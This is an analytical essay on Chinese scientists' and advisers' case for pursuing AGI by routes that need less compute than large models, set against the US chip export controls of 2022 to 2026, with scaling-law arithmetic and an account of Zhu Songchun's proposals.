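# Chinese arguments for a different route to AGI as an answer to the US lead in computing power

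## The argument and the chip controls it responds to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual tasks. The main attempts to build it, in both the United States and China, use large models. These are neural networks that have billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) and learn from huge collections of text and other data. Developers have improved them largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. Both require computing power, or compute, which depends on how many chips a developer has, how good they are and how long they run. American firms have more and better chips, and since October 2022 the US government has used export controls to limit which chips Chinese firms can buy. Some Chinese scientists and political advisers respond that China should stop following the US route and build general AI on other principles.

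Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows.

1. Progress by building ever larger models depends on compute.
2. The United States leads in compute and can restrict how much of it China gets.
3. A country that follows the United States along that route will therefore stay behind.
4. Other routes to AGI exist, and they need much less compute.
5. China can pursue those routes at least as well as the United States can.

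From these it follows that China should put its main effort into the other routes.

This argument is a reconstruction, and the people who make it stress different parts. Zhu Songchun, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and sits on a national advisory body, talks as much about confidence as about chips. In *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an interview translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), he describes a "U.S.-dominated narrative" in which data, compute and chips are barriers no other country can overcome. Zhu argues that this narrative discourages investors and engineers elsewhere and draws the world's capital to American firms, which widens the gap. He proposes "independence of thought" and a strategy like that of the board game Go, in which a player considers the whole board rather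 than isolated victories.

The belief that progress depends on compute can benefit American companies and still be true. The argument for a different route depends on whether there are routes to AGI that need less compute, and no evidence about chips can establish that there are.

### Three views that use the argument differently

People who don't want China to copy the American approach disagree about what it should do instead. Some want China to build on other principles because they believe large models cannot lead to AGI (the replacement view). Others want China to keep building large models but get more out of each chip through better algorithms and engineering (the efficiency view). A third group wants China to fund large models and several other routes at once because, they argue, nobody knows which will work (the portfolio view). The three views rely on the five steps to very different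 degrees.

| Step | Replacement view | Efficiency view | Portfolio view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-model progress depends on compute | Not needed | Needed | Adds weight |
| The US leads in compute and can restrict China's | Not needed | Needed | Adds weight |
| A follower on that route stays behind | Not needed | Rejected | Adds weight |
| Other routes exist and need much less compute | Needed, at least that they exist | Not needed | Need only be plausible |
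| China can pursue them at least as well | Needed | Not needed | Well enough to justify funding |

The argument in the replacement column hardly depends on chips, though its supporters mention them often, because it assumes that large models will never reach AGI. Someone who believes this ought to give China the same advice even if Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, could sell there without limit. A chip shortage makes the advice more urgent and more persuasive to officials, but it does not make large models any less capable of reaching AGI. One way to test whether the export controls created the position is to check what its supporters were recommending before October 2022.

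Supporters of the efficiency view accept that compute matters and that China has less of it, but deny that China must therefore stay behind. Their best-known example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply trained models drew wide attention in 2025. Their argument does not depend on an alternative theory of intelligence, but it does require Chinese engineers to find efficiency gains faster than American engineers do, or American engineers to be slow to adopt them.

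The case for funding a portfolio of approaches to AGI rests on uncertainty about which will work. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) lists five ways in which someone might in principle build a broadly capable AI, including imitating human behaviour with algorithms, reverse-engineering the brain, and joining brains to computers. It adds that no one knows for certain how such an AI will come about. That is a respectable reason to spread funding, but it does not settle how much each approach should get. A government could spend 95% of its budget on large models and the rest on everything else, and still have a portfolio. When Hannas and colleagues surveyed Chinese laboratories in 2022, approaches heavy in data and compute were getting most of the resources and attention in China, as they were everywhere else.

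The same person can hold more than one of these views, or appear to. In CSET's summary of the Zhu interview, Zhu calls for a different course from the American focus on large language models, which leans towards replacement. In the same summary, he also calls for a portfolio of approaches pursued at once, including models of human cognition, new algorithms and "small data".

### What more compute buys

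The first three steps of the argument rest on how large models improve, and here there are measurements.

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have given that token a higher probability. The loss is the average error of these predictions, calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. A model that always predicted the correct token with certainty would have a loss of zero, but ordinary writing is not that predictable, so real models stay well above zero.

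*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, two to make the guess and four to work out the correction. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, takes a hundred times the compute.

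Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, then trained many models of the type called the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data or compute grew, provided the other two were not holding the model back. Regularities of this kind are called scaling laws. For compute, spent in the best way on a model of the right size, the law was

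L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the compute and C₀ a constant. Put differently, loss is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.05.

With an exponent that small, loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

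Suppose two laboratories use the same methods, but the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1. If the follower's model has a loss of 3.00, the leader's will have a loss of 2.67. The follower then finds a training method that reaches any given loss with a tenth of the compute. Its loss drops to 2.67, which closes the gap without any extra chips. Proponents of the efficiency view hope for this result, and the arithmetic behind it is correct.

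But if the leader reads the follower's paper and adopts the method, its 10 units do the work of 100 and its loss falls to 2.38. The follower, at 2.67, is behind again by the same proportion as before. The formula depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, so once both sides have the same methods, only the difference in hardware is left. A follower can stay level only by keeping its methods secret or by finding new ones faster than the leader adopts them. Even when the leader catches up on methods, the follower's own model has improved, and the absolute gap in loss has narrowed slightly, from 0.33 to 0.29. That may be enough for a country that wants useful AI more than it wants first place.

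Later researchers, including Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, revised the 2020 formula by adding a constant to the power law, so that loss falls towards a floor above zero, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts. The power law then governs only the part of the loss above that floor, so the percentages in the example are not a forecast for any current model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats such laws as local descriptions of particular experiments, with slopes that differ between settings.

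Sceptics of scaling will point to the exponent and question whether an 11% lower loss is worth ten times as much compute. Supporters will answer that hardly any other field of engineering can predict the return on its next investment so well, and that loss is a poor guide to what the improvement is worth. The formula can't be used to work out what new things a model could do with an 11% lower loss.

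Kaplan and colleagues did not test the claim that other routes need much less compute. They measured Transformers trained on text and, for comparison, LSTMs, an older kind of network, but nothing like the systems that Zhu and others have in mind. A system built on different principles might improve far more steeply with compute, or not improve with it at all, and the only way to find out is to build one and measure it.

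### The export controls, 2022 to 2026

The remaining step in the argument concerns American power over the supply of chips. The United States did restrict China's supply, but some chips still got through, and it changed the restrictions and at times reversed them.

The United States had begun imposing chip controls on China before 2022, mostly company by company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the first Trump administration put Chinese firms such as Huawei on the Entity List, a register of organisations that may receive certain US goods only under licence. In 2020 it extended the controls to any firm in the world using US technology to make chips for Huawei. Chinese researchers therefore had reason to worry about their chip supply some years before the general controls, which matters for dating the argument.

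The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the general controls on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters would need a licence to send China high-performance computing chips or parts for supercomputers. The package also restricted equipment for Chinese factories making advanced chips (for logic chips, those at 16 or 14 nanometres and below) and stopped Americans from helping such factories without a licence. The measures took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October.

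The limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China. According to the Congressional Research Service, these moved data between chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which put them under the threshold. DeepSeek later used the H800.

A year later the bureau closed that gap. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), issued on 17 October 2023, it dropped the speed of the connection between chips as a test and added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size. It also required a licence for sales of controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, so that firms could not buy through foreign subsidiaries. According to the official text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the chip rule took effect on 17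 November. Nvidia again designed a new chip for China, the H20, which had fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory, a combination better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

On 2 December 2024 the bureau turned to memory and to China's own chip industry. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and on 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software tool. The bureau also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Earlier announcements had focused mainly on weapons and surveillance, but this one listed slowing China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare as one of its two objectives.

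The policy then changed several times in 2025. In January the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant partly to stop China from getting compute through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, which had never been enforced. Nvidia (2025) reported in a filing to the US securities regulator that the government had told it on 9 April that even the H20 now needed a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The administration reversed that decision in July, according to a text by David Feith on the Hudson Institute's website. In August the bureau approved sales of the H20 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service.

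President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a considerably stronger chip, in return for a 25% payment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the administration did this through a 25% import tariff on 14 January 2026, collected when the chips entered the United States for testing, and a new licensing rule the next day. Under that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming that they would refuse it. Chips had to stay under set limits for processing performance and memory speed, a US laboratory had to test the shipments, and China could receive no more than half as many units as were sold for use in the United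 States.

Permission did not at first lead to sales. *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement, told a House committee on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had yet to sell a single H200 to China. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Beijing encouraging firms to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and cites a forecast that domestic suppliers would take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. By then the shortage of American chips was partly China's own choice, so Washington alone did not decide how much compute China had.

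Since 2023 a Chinese company had needed a licence to buy controlled chips through a subsidiary abroad, and the bureau repeated on 31 May 2026 that it still did (Baker McKenzie, 2026). But a large gap remained, because a Chinese company could rent chips that somebody else owned, for example in a data centre in Malaysia, and use them over the internet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, targets that practice. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for "significant"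 at 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. The January rule on the H200 set its ceiling at 21,000 units per chip, so fewer than 600 chips of that power, a small cluster for a large AI developer, would exceed the threshold.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media companies are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau will decide applications case by case and is taking public comments until January 2027, so it was not yet clear in early December how much the rule would hurt the Chinese laboratories that relied on rented chips.

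### Who hears the advice in Beijing

Chinese scientists can advise on national strategy through several channels, which differ greatly in influence. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), to which Zhu belongs, is an advisory body with more than 2,000 national members from the parties, professions and other groups. It meets in full each March. Members submit thousands of proposals, and the ministries concerned are expected to reply but not obliged to act. A CPPCC proposal is therefore good evidence of what a well-placed scientist wanted, but not of what the government meant to do. The National People's Congress (NPC) is the legislature, and its Standing Committee, which passes laws between the yearly sessions, also invites experts to lecture to it. An invitation shows that someone senior thought the subject worth hearing about, but not that legislation is planned.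 Study sessions of the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party, count for much more. Experts speak there too, but officials act on the remarks the party leader makes afterwards, which may or may not follow the expert's line. Academicians are scientists whom the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering has elected for life. The title gives them no power to make decisions, but it helps them join expert panels and write internal reports. Because much of that advice stays private, its influence is the hardest to trace.

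### What 通用人工智能 means

The Chinese term at the centre of these debates, 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*), is hard to translate. It combines 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose") with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). Translators can render it as "artificial general intelligence", which suggests a machine that matches the human mind, or as "general-purpose AI", which might mean only a system with many uses.

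Specialists have disagreed over whether to translate the Chinese term as "general AI" or "AGI", and some have changed their position. Hannas and colleagues argued in 2022 that "general AI" was better because, in the hundreds of Chinese documents they had examined, the term referred to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of, equal or exceed human intelligence. The translator of the Zhu interview followed them and wrote "general purpose AI" throughout. But Hannas and Chang set the distinction aside in a later interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*. Their team had by then studied thousands of documents and found that Chinese writers used the Chinese term and "AGI" interchangeably, often putting the English letters in brackets after the Chinese. They also said that Pei Wang, a colleague of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, had proposed the Chinese term for the idea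 that Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI.

The later view is based on more reading and fits the history of the word, so "AGI" is a fair translation when a scientist such as Zhu is discussing the ultimate aim of the field. Government documents need more care, because an official who writes of promoting 通用人工智能 in industry may mean chatbots and office software that companies can already buy. Translating that as a national programme for human-level AI would make an industrial policy sound far more ambitious than it is. The surrounding text usually shows whether the passage is about products and adoption or about machines that reason and learn across the whole range of human tasks.

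## 2017 to September 2022: the case against scaling before the chip controls

Zhu Songchun turned away from data-hungry AI in 2010, twelve years before the general chip controls, so he was not responding to a chip shortage. *小时浅谈人工智能*, a set of slides on his career, gives 2010 as the year he took up cognitive science and common-sense reasoning and arrived at "small data, big tasks". He was then a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and he developed the idea partly on projects for DARPA, the US military's research agency. He already had experience with the data-heavy approach, having founded an institute in Hubei province in 2004 that was among the first in the world to label images on a large scale.

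### The crow and the parrot

Zhu explained his position in a long Chinese essay in 2017, using the examples of a parrot and a crow. A parrot can repeat a sentence after hearing it often enough, but it doesn't connect the words with objects, people or causes. Zhu compared the chatbots of the day to parrots. The crow, which lived wild in a Japanese city, could not crack nuts just by dropping them, so it dropped them on a road for cars to crush. Eating in traffic was dangerous, so it moved to a wire above a pedestrian crossing. It dropped its nuts there, waited for the lights to stop the cars, then walked out and ate.

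Nobody had trained the crow on millions of labelled examples, and it could not learn from repeated mistakes in traffic because one could kill it. Zhu estimated that its brain is less than 1% of the size of a human brain and uses 0.1 to 0.2 watts. He concluded that a solution exists, since an animal can perceive, reason, learn and act for itself with little data and very little energy, but that nobody yet knew how to reproduce this scientifically. He granted that "parrot" systems might do well commercially in particular applications.

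Zhu called most deep learning "big data for small tasks". An engineer picks one task, such as recognising faces, writes a simple formula for the error and trains a model on many examples. The model may do that task well, but it can't apply what it has learned to another task or explain its results. Zhu instead wanted a single system shaped by many tasks, with little data for each.

Designers give such a system a body with basic actions, a range of possible models of the world, and values that determine what it tries to achieve. Zhu compared these to what genes give an animal. The system then watches to learn which things tend to occur together, and acts to learn what causes what. Its current task determines which details matter. For example, someone fetching a cup from across the room needs only a rough idea of where it is, and can correct the estimate on the way.

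The system has to infer everything else. Zhu's example was a photograph of his own kitchen. A viewer works out the size of the room from the usual height of chairs and tables, sees where one could pour water or sit down, knows that a hanging lamp must be attached to something, and guesses whether the woman in the picture is thirsty. None of this is in the pixels. Zhu put the visible share of what we understand at about 5%, a figure he borrowed from astronomers' estimates of ordinary matter in the universe as an analogy, not a measurement. His programs recorded their conclusions in a "parse graph", which breaks a scene down into objects, possible actions and causes, much as a grammarian breaks down a sentence. A program generates candidate graphs from a probabilistic grammar and looks for one that fits the image and is physically possible.

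Zhu's group had tried this on a small scale. In a 2015 experiment led by his student Zhu Yixin, the researchers showed a program one example of a task, such as digging soil, and then had it choose from objects it had not seen used that way. It ranked a shovel first and a brush second among tools, and a pan first and a cup second among household objects. It also worked out where to hold the object, which part should touch the soil and how to move it. The program did learn from very little data, but the setting was narrow, and the program started with built-in physics and a repertoire of human actions.

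### Why built-in knowledge saves data

A standard result in learning theory, the field that Leslie Valiant founded in 1984 and taught to Zhu at Harvard, shows what such a head start is worth. Suppose a learner must find the right rule in a set of H possible rules, and that it keeps any rule that fits all the examples it has seen. If the examples are a random sample of the cases it will face later, it needs at most

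m = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples to bring its error rate below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 2^1000 possible rules, an error rate of 10% and 95% confidence, that comes to about 7,000 examples. If the learner already knows enough physics to exclude all but 2^10 of the rules, about 100 will do.

Building in knowledge reduces the number of examples a program needs, but if that knowledge wrongly excludes the right rule, no number of examples will let the program learn it. The formula also covers only the number of examples, not the amount of computation. A program that imagines many possible actions and checks each against the laws of physics may need little data but a great deal of compute. Zhu's evidence for low energy use came from the crow rather than from his software, so his case for needing less computing power, on which the later argument about chips depends, was less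 developed than his case for needing less data.

Zhu himself raised another objection, that what an animal is born with comes from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which looks like training on an enormous amount of data. He conceded that the objection had some merit, but answered that AI researchers usually study only the last stage, the few decades in which an individual learns. He also admitted that psychologists had not managed to list the tasks people care about, which leaves "big tasks" without a clear definition.

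Other researchers in China asked similar questions in 2017. *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (活动家, 2017), a transcript on an events website, records a panel in Beijing in May on whether to keep pursuing general AI through deep learning on big data or look for another way. The speakers included Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University. In December, Liu (2017), deputy head of Microsoft Research Asia, asked in the slides *机器学习的大数据思辨* how to make deep learning less dependent on big data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had just mastered Go without human games, but Liu pointed out that Go has fixed rules, so a computer can generate as many practice games as needed. Most tasks have no comparable source of data.

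Liu suggested that people can learn from a few examples either because they have already learned many related tasks or because they inherit useful mental structures from their ancestors. He also noted that people do badly at unfamiliar, unnatural tasks, such as sorting strings of ones and zeros into classes. If the first explanation is right, a machine might gain the same ability by first training on a huge variety of material, after which it would need only a few examples of anything new. Developers came to use large language models in roughly this way. Human learning from small data is therefore weaker evidence against large models than the crow example suggests.

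### The wording of the 2017 plan

In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan), a national strategy with the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The State Council also wanted major breakthroughs in brain-inspired AI by then, and grouped the field with advanced machine learning and quantum computing as research that might change the paradigm of AI. It asked for theories of how the brain encodes, remembers and reasons, and for energy-efficient chips modelled on the brain. It also promised support for exploratory work outside the scientific consensus.

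Whether the plan mentions AGI depends on how one phrase is translated. In a box listing eight fields of basic theory, the last topic under the first field, "big data intelligence", is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. This can mean "mathematical models and theories of data-driven AGI" or "mathematical models and theories of data-driven general-purpose AI". The term 通用人工智能 appears nowhere else in the plan.

Hannas, Chang and two co-authors gave the phrase great weight in a 2023 study for CSET. They wrote that China had announced in the plan its intent to create AGI, and that the plan names general AI as a key to dominating the field and presents brain-inspired AI as a path to it. Matthew Johnson reads the phrase similarly in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025. But later in the same article he writes that Chinese policy in 2017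 and 2018 "stopped short" of using the term, which contradicts the phrase he quoted.

The English translator of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article from the Chinese army's newspaper, objects in an introduction that Johnson did not deal properly with the phrase's ambiguity, and that much of his evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better. Participants in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, cite an article that flatly denies the 2017 plan had a goal of building AGI. One participant concludes that the phrase is ambiguous.

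Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council also used 通用 to describe chips and software, where it plainly means "general-purpose". But the disputed phrase appears in a list of basic research topics, not products, and the speakers in Beijing two months earlier had used the same Chinese word for a distant scientific goal, so "AGI" is a defensible translation. The claim that the plan made AGI a national goal is much harder to defend, because the phrase is only one topic in one entry of a box. The State Council did write of matching or exceeding human intelligence, but it was describing "hybrid-augmented intelligence", in which people and machines work together.

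CSET's link between general AI and the brain is weaker still. Brain-inspired computing is the seventh entry in the box, and the State Council did not connect it with the phrase in the first entry. In either translation, the only general AI in the plan is "data-driven", the approach Zhu was arguing against.

### What the state then funded

Funding for alternatives followed. The 2020 call for projects under the national AI programme, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, listed neural networks based on the structure of the brain first, followed by spiking networks, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses. The reasons given for the first topic were technical. Existing networks needed large amounts of labelled data, coped badly with change, were hard to interpret and wasted energy. Applicants had to build a model of at least a million neurons that could match existing performance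 with about a tenth of the labelled data. The call did not ask for a replacement for large models, and its overall aim was to catch up with the leading countries and then overtake them.

Zhu left UCLA in the same year and became founding director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). According to the Jamestown Foundation, the Beijing city government and the national ministries for science and for education backed the institute, with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. Hannas and colleagues report that its stated aims were a "grand unified theory" of intelligence and a "general intelligent agent", and that it planned to employ a thousand researchers. The first aim came from Zhu's essay, where he wanted to unite vision, language, reasoning, robotics, machine learning and the study of games and ethics in one science. The institute's leaders also cited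 competition, saying they expected AGI to be "the focus of international AI competition" over the coming decade. In November 2021 the city announced an AGI park near the institute, due to open in 2024.

Hannas and colleagues described about 30 Chinese organisations in 2022 to see how much similar work was going on elsewhere. They chose them by professional standing, achievements, published research and declared intentions, and sorted them into mainstream computing, brain-inspired research, and links between brains and computers. The labels fit poorly. BIGAI is in the mainstream group, while the builder of one of China's best-known large models is in the brain-inspired one. Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Lab in Shenzhen, was moving towards brain-inspired methods while his laboratory was training language models. Counting institutes by label is therefore a poor way to estimate how many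 Chinese scientists had given up on large models.

The 2023 study looked at papers instead. CSET searched in Chinese and English for research from 2018 to 2022 on a dozen subjects it considered steps towards AGI, including memory, common sense, embodiment and learning from few examples. It discarded thousands of papers on routine applications, followed up the best papers' authors and topics, and ended with 850 papers by more than 2,000 people. Peking University appeared on 153 of them, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences on 152, Tsinghua on 139 and BIGAI on 39. CSET credits five Beijing institutions with 70% of the collection, but it got that figure by adding up their individual totals. A paper with authors at both Peking University and BIGAI seems to count twice, so the true share is probably lower.

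These numbers show that a substantial community was working on the problems Zhu cared about, and that most of this work came before October 2022. They don't measure the community's share of Chinese AI research, because the authors selected only papers they considered relevant. The authors also acknowledge that nobody else could reproduce their expert judgements exactly. They counted machine-learning papers as "brain-inspired" if the aim was a human-like skill, whether or not the method drew on knowledge of the brain. Many of the 850 papers are as consistent with improving large models as with seeking an alternative to them.

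### Wu Dao and the other large models

While this research was going on, state-backed laboratories were scaling up. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018 under Huang Tiejun, released Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021. Hannas and colleagues compare it to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from the year before, except that Wu Dao handled images as well as text. The academy had a mandate to draw on neuroscience, but it also treated a large model as a step toward general AI. Wu Dao's makers said it was meant to help machines "think like humans and move toward general AI".

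Other institutions also built large models. Pengcheng Lab, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments had set up, worked with Huawei and Peking University on Pangu α, a language model with 200 billion parameters. It also worked with the search company Baidu on ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had 260 billion. The Institute of Automation built Zidong Taichu, with 100 billion, and called it a first step from perception towards general intelligence. The institute also ran a centre for brain-inspired AI, and the institute's director, Xu Bo, worked in that field.

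This put the portfolio view into practice about a year before the general chip controls made it look necessary. Large models were still well ahead of the other approaches in the portfolio. Zhu could reasonably say that his approach had official support by 2021, but not that the state preferred it.

### Chips before October 2022

Officials and scientists did worry about chips in these years. In its 2017 plan, the State Council admitted that China was well behind in high-end chips, as well as in basic theory, core algorithms, equipment and materials, and treated all of these as gaps to close. But its main strategic reason for funding unproven ideas was the "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) it hoped to gain through original research. Expecting the next paradigm to matter was reason enough to look for it early, whether or not anyone restricted China's supplies.

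The argument closest to the later one came from Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in a 2018 lecture to the NPC Standing Committee. Tan said that AI had made breakthroughs only on specialised tasks and that general AI was still "in its starting phase" (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). He said that current systems were weak at abstraction and reasoning, and that deep learning needed people to design the networks, set the conditions, and collect and label the data. He listed data, energy consumption, generalisation, interpretability, reliability and security as bottlenecks, and said that researchers were preparing theories for the period after deep learning. He also warned against expecting general AI soon.

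Later in the lecture, Tan discussed China's dependence on foreign technology. Earlier that year, the United States had barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that could not manage without their parts. Tan called this a disaster China must not repeat, and said he was worried about imports of core electronic components, high-end general-purpose chips and basic software. American firms also led in servers, operating systems, open-source algorithms and cloud services. He said no Chinese firm was in the top ten of a ranking of more than 100 AI chip companies.

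As a remedy, Tan proposed a programme of home-grown technology that included low-energy AI chips and "brain-like intelligence". Four years before the general controls, a senior scientist was thus discussing the limits of deep learning, the danger of American restrictions and brain-inspired research in a single lecture to China's legislature. But he never made the later argument that brain-like intelligence would let China do without better chips. He recommended brain-like intelligence because it might produce major new theory, and better Chinese chips because foreign ones were unreliable.

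Zhu's essay also discusses hardware, in terms of energy. A colleague had joked that a robot able to work for long periods like a person would need two miniature nuclear power stations, one to run it and one to cool it. When Zhu complained about dependence in 2017, he meant dependence on foreign code. He said Chinese teams were topping international rankings by downloading other people's programs and tuning them, and he told one proud company that it could not have competed if the originals had not been public.

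The earlier American restrictions on Huawei's chip supply did not change the direction of large-model work. Pengcheng Lab responded by training the large model Pangu α on Chinese hardware, a computing system called Cloud Brain II that it had developed with Huawei. Officials may have discussed other responses in private, but in their publications before October 2022, they and their scientific advisers argued for different principles by citing the weaknesses of deep learning and the hope of reaching the next paradigm first.

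## October 2022 to 2024: what national advisory bodies were told

The United States announced its general chip controls on 7 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The controls gave supporters of a different route to AGI a practical argument they had barely used before, while ChatGPT was the best public demonstration so far of the case for large models. A change in Chinese scientists' advice to the government after 2022 could therefore have come from either event. The best clue to which one is who brought up chips and what they wanted done about them.

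### Zhu's proposal of March 2023

The first major occasion for public advice was the Two Sessions in March 2023, when the NPC and the CPPCC held their annual meetings. Zhu Songchun submitted a proposal to the CPPCC, which opened on 4 March, asking China to treat AGI as a present-day "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and, in 1970, its first satellite. In press reports translated in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, Zhu called AGI the strategic high ground of technological competition for the next ten to twenty years and said its influence was on a par with that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology.

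Zhu's main arguments were about national rivalry and money. He said that AGI would disrupt military affairs, industry, social governance and "cognitive confrontation", and that the first country to build a truly general intelligent agent would hold the winning card. He noted that Microsoft had invested more than $3 billion in OpenAI by 2022 and was going to add $10 billion. He also said, without naming his source, that the United States had spent more than $2 billion on AGI research in university laboratories. He feared that the gap between China and the United States would keep widening. He asked for the national government to plan and set up domestically controlled clusters of research, industry and investment funds that would together cover the whole chain.

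In the published passages, Zhu did not mention chips, say that China was short of compute, or claim that his kind of AI would need less of it. At most, he implied these points. "Domestically controlled" may well include hardware, and the comparison with the bomb programme would remind a Chinese audience of a time when foreign powers withheld technology and China managed without their help.

He told the CPPCC that many Chinese experts had thought AGI unreachable six months earlier, and that ChatGPT had since made it seem within reach. In the quoted passages, he did not say that large models were a dead end. ChatGPT descends from the chatbots he had compared to parrots in 2017, so he was using the success of an approach he rejected to win support for a goal that both approaches shared. This was sensible lobbying, but it blurred his scientific case. An official who knew only these passages could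 have responded to the proposal by funding a Chinese ChatGPT.

The comparison with the bomb is also weak because Chinese scientists knew that a bomb could be built and roughly how. Four other countries had already tested one when China did so in 1964. A state can concentrate people and money on a target of that kind. Zhu was asking for the same concentration on a problem that nobody knew how to solve, where picking one team early might mean picking the wrong one. Large models fitted the comparison better by 2023, because OpenAI had shown that they worked. A year later another scientist used the same slogan to ask for large models and chips.

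### Who mentioned chips in 2023

Other delegates at the same meetings did talk about hardware, and they wanted China to build large models. Liu Qingfeng, an NPC deputy, is the chairman of iFlytek, a partly state-owned company known for speech recognition. In March 2023 he proposed that China speed up its work on "cognitive" large models and run them on Chinese computing hardware, storage and operating systems. He also wanted a public computing platform where research institutes and start-ups could train models, and a national data store for them to use. The South China Morning Post's *China is playing catch-up in a ChatGPT world, Chinese lawmaker says* reports him saying that Chinese developers still had to work out general pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the two main stages in making a system like ChatGPT.

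Kou Gang, a professor at the Southwestern University of Finance and Economics and a CPPCC member, said that foreign companies held a near-monopoly on the hardware and software beneath large models. He thought China also wasted some of its compute, because demand rose and fell at different times in different regions but computing centres could not pass work across provincial borders. Each centre ran its own system under its own rules. Kou recommended joining them into one network that could send jobs to idle machines. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security software company 360, said less about hardware. He wanted a large technology company and a research institute to form a partnership like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI.

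In these reports, the chip shortage was a reason to make Chinese chips and share the existing ones. Only someone who already believed in another route to AGI would see it as a reason to move away from large models, and the best-placed person who believed in one had not made that argument.

### The official reply

Ministries are supposed to answer CPPCC proposals, but no reply to Zhu's has come to light. Proposals are hard to follow up from outside because their texts are not public, as Nancy Yu points out in *Two Sessions on AI*, a later ChinaTalk article on the 2024 meetings. The public sees only press coverage, often based on what members tell reporters.

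The science minister, Wang Zhigang, took questions about ChatGPT on 5 March 2023, a day after the CPPCC opened. According to Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023), he used the footballer Lionel Messi to explain it. He said of basic research in general that its paths are often unclear and its failure rate is high, and that the state should tolerate failure and support people who work for years without attention. Zhu could have cited this in support of his case, but Wang was not replying to him.

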